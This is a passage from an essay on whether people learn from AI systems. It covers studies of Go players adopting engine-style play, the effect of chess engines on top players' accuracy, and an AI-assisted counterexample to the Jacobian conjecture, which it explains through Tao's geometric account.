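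But soldiers may also have had less time to practise, which would hold them back with or without a program. A comparison with players who served before 2016 would help test this. If military service slowed them just as much, the new programs would not explain the gap.

### Understanding or memorised openings

A Go player can copy an engine's opening without understanding it. This could explain why the gains are larger early in the game, although early moves also leave the most room for general ideas about where to play.

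*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep increase since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as a program like AlphaGo Zero. This is compatible with the rise in new moves, because a move copied from an engine can be new to human play. Neither result can show whether players understood the moves they chose. A more informative test would be how well they reply after an opponent leaves the prepared line, when they have to choose a move themselves.

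Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked beyond the opening and measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. To find the links, they placed a stone at random and saw how a program's estimate of who would own each area changed. Two areas are strongly linked if they are close together and the estimates for them tend to change together.

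They call the overall result "tension" and calculate it as the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix of links. It roughly measures how much a disturbance in one place can spread and grow. The table shows how this works for four groups of stones when every link has a strength of 1.

| How the four groups are linked | Tension |
|---|---|
| Two separate pairs | 1.00 |
| In a row, each linked to the next | 1.62 |
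| Each linked to all the others | 3.00 |

In the first case, a player can deal with one pair at a time. In the last, a move that helps one group may endanger the other three.

Tension is higher in professional games played since 2016 than in those from 2000 to 2015, and comes close to the level in Leela Zero's games. Ordinary improvement alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because tension falls as players progress from beginner to master. Beginners create tangled local fights, while modern professionals seem to leave several connected problems open across the whole board.

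These results cover the first 200 moves, and tension peaks in the middle of the game, where memorised sequences are of little use. That makes the results better evidence of a lasting change in how people play than new openings are. But a copied opening could still lead players into more complicated positions than they would have chosen. Cerioli and colleagues also found that people's error rates in balanced games rise steadily through the late middle game, while engines' error rates stay low. Professionals may have learned to enter complex positions without learning to handle them as well as a machine.

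The increase also began too early for AlphaGo to explain all of it. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, started to rise after 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Cerioli and colleagues note that programs such as Crazy Stone appeared around the time the rise began. Professionals probably learned little about strategy from those programs, which were much weaker than they were, so other changes in the professional game may have started the trend. Cerioli and colleagues had no comparison group of recent professionals without access to AI, which would have helped to settle the cause.

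### Whether chess players took up AlphaZero's ideas

Bilalić and colleagues looked for similar changes in chess. They examined 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 under the age of 20, the top 20 over 65, and their opponents. They compared each move with the choice of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. They left out the first ten moves of each game to reduce the influence of memorised openings, although top players often prepare further than that.

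The best players improved gradually over most of the period. Their accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of each year's best engine, but this is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, since any two things that rise over the same decades will be correlated. The young players are more interesting because they improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet became widely available. They could have learned from engines, databases of games or stronger opponents online.

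No similar improvement followed AlphaZero. The accuracy of the top players and the juniors fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of the pandemic and faster games. The older players improved in the 2010s, but they had started improving before the new engines appeared.

The results in chess differ from those in Go partly because chess players could already learn from excellent engines. Conventional engines had surpassed the best human players by the mid-2000s, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the neural-network engines added fewer than 30 rating points. Go players went from programs they could easily beat to one they couldn't beat at all.

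Accuracy may also fail to measure what players learned. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his "hero" in 2019 and said his style had changed a great deal. He gave up pieces for long-term advantages more often, and went 125 games without losing between July 2018 and October 2020. Yet his accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was slightly below its peak in the early 2010s.

Suppose Carlsen makes a sacrifice that Stockfish scores slightly lower than the safest move, but his opponent faces a difficult problem and makes a larger mistake. Carlsen's accuracy falls even though the sacrifice worked. Harder positions can also lower both players' accuracy. Researchers could test this by comparing players in equally difficult positions and checking whether their opponents make more mistakes after such sacrifices.

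Carlsen's unbeaten run is not enough to show that AlphaZero made him stronger, since he was already the best player in the world. But his case suggests that a player can adopt a machine's ideas without playing more like the machine on average. The same could be true of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles.

### A counterexample that is easy to check

Mathematicians can also learn from a machine's answer, but they may first have to find out why it works. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

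The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches or shrinks small regions. If it is never zero, two different points that are close enough together always have different results. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, no two points anywhere have the same result, and another polynomial map reverses the first.

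The counterexample turns three numbers (x, y, z) into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is always −2, which a computer algebra program can confirm almost at once. But the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, xy is −3/2, so the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two give zero.

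Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date their computer-checked proof to July 20, the day Alpöge announced the map. Checking the map doesn't require knowing where its formulas came from, but finding them would require picking out a map that works from an enormous number that don't.

The mathematician Terence Tao explains the difficulty in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have terms up to degree 18. All 1,329 possible terms besides the constant have to cancel (Tao's post gives 1,299, apparently a slip). Each formula is a polynomial in three variables with only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 for all three formulas. A blind search would therefore be very unlikely to succeed.

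### Rebuilding the counterexample from an idea

Other mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation for the cancellations, and Tao rewrote it in simpler terms on July 21. It starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. If the product is a cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3, the linear factor could have any of the three roots, and the quadratic has the other two. Three different pairs therefore give the same product, so we can't tell from the product alone which pair we started with.

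When the cubic changes only slightly, we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. If the roots were 1, 2 and 3, the linear factor had root 1, and the roots then move slightly to 1.01, 1.98 and 3.02, the linear factor's root must now be 1.01. Multiplication is therefore reversible close to any given pair of factors but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

Two problems remain. First, doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. Tao removes this freedom by setting a quantity called the resultant to 1, which also ensures that the two factors have no root in common. Second, the possible pairs now form a curved four-dimensional set, while the counterexample needs ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao takes a slice of the set by fixing one coefficient of the cubic at 1. If the linear factor has coefficients a and b, and the quadratic has c, d and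 e, the slice contains the pairs that satisfy

a²e − abd + cb² = 1 and ad + bc = 1

When a is not zero, we can choose a, b and c and solve for d and e. When a is zero, the equations become cb² = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c are both 1, while d and e can be anything. Tao shows that these two cases fit together smoothly, so three ordinary coordinates describe the whole slice. In those coordinates, multiplication becomes the machine's map, apart from simple changes of variable.

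This explains most of the cancellations that looked accidental. Tao still calls the last step a miracle, because most similar slices don't turn into ordinary space, and he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason why this one does. The explanation also doesn't establish how Claude Fable found the map. It could have followed a similar idea or arrived at the formulas another way.

Tao got much further than Roycroft in much less time, but the tasks were very different. Tao had to explain one object, with help from other mathematicians' work and a chatbot that checked some of the calculations, while Roycroft had to play well in millions of positions without help. A closer equivalent of a transfer test would check whether mathematicians who study the multiplication idea can use it on related problems. For example, the conjecture is still open in two dimensions, and nobody yet knows whether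 the idea will help there.
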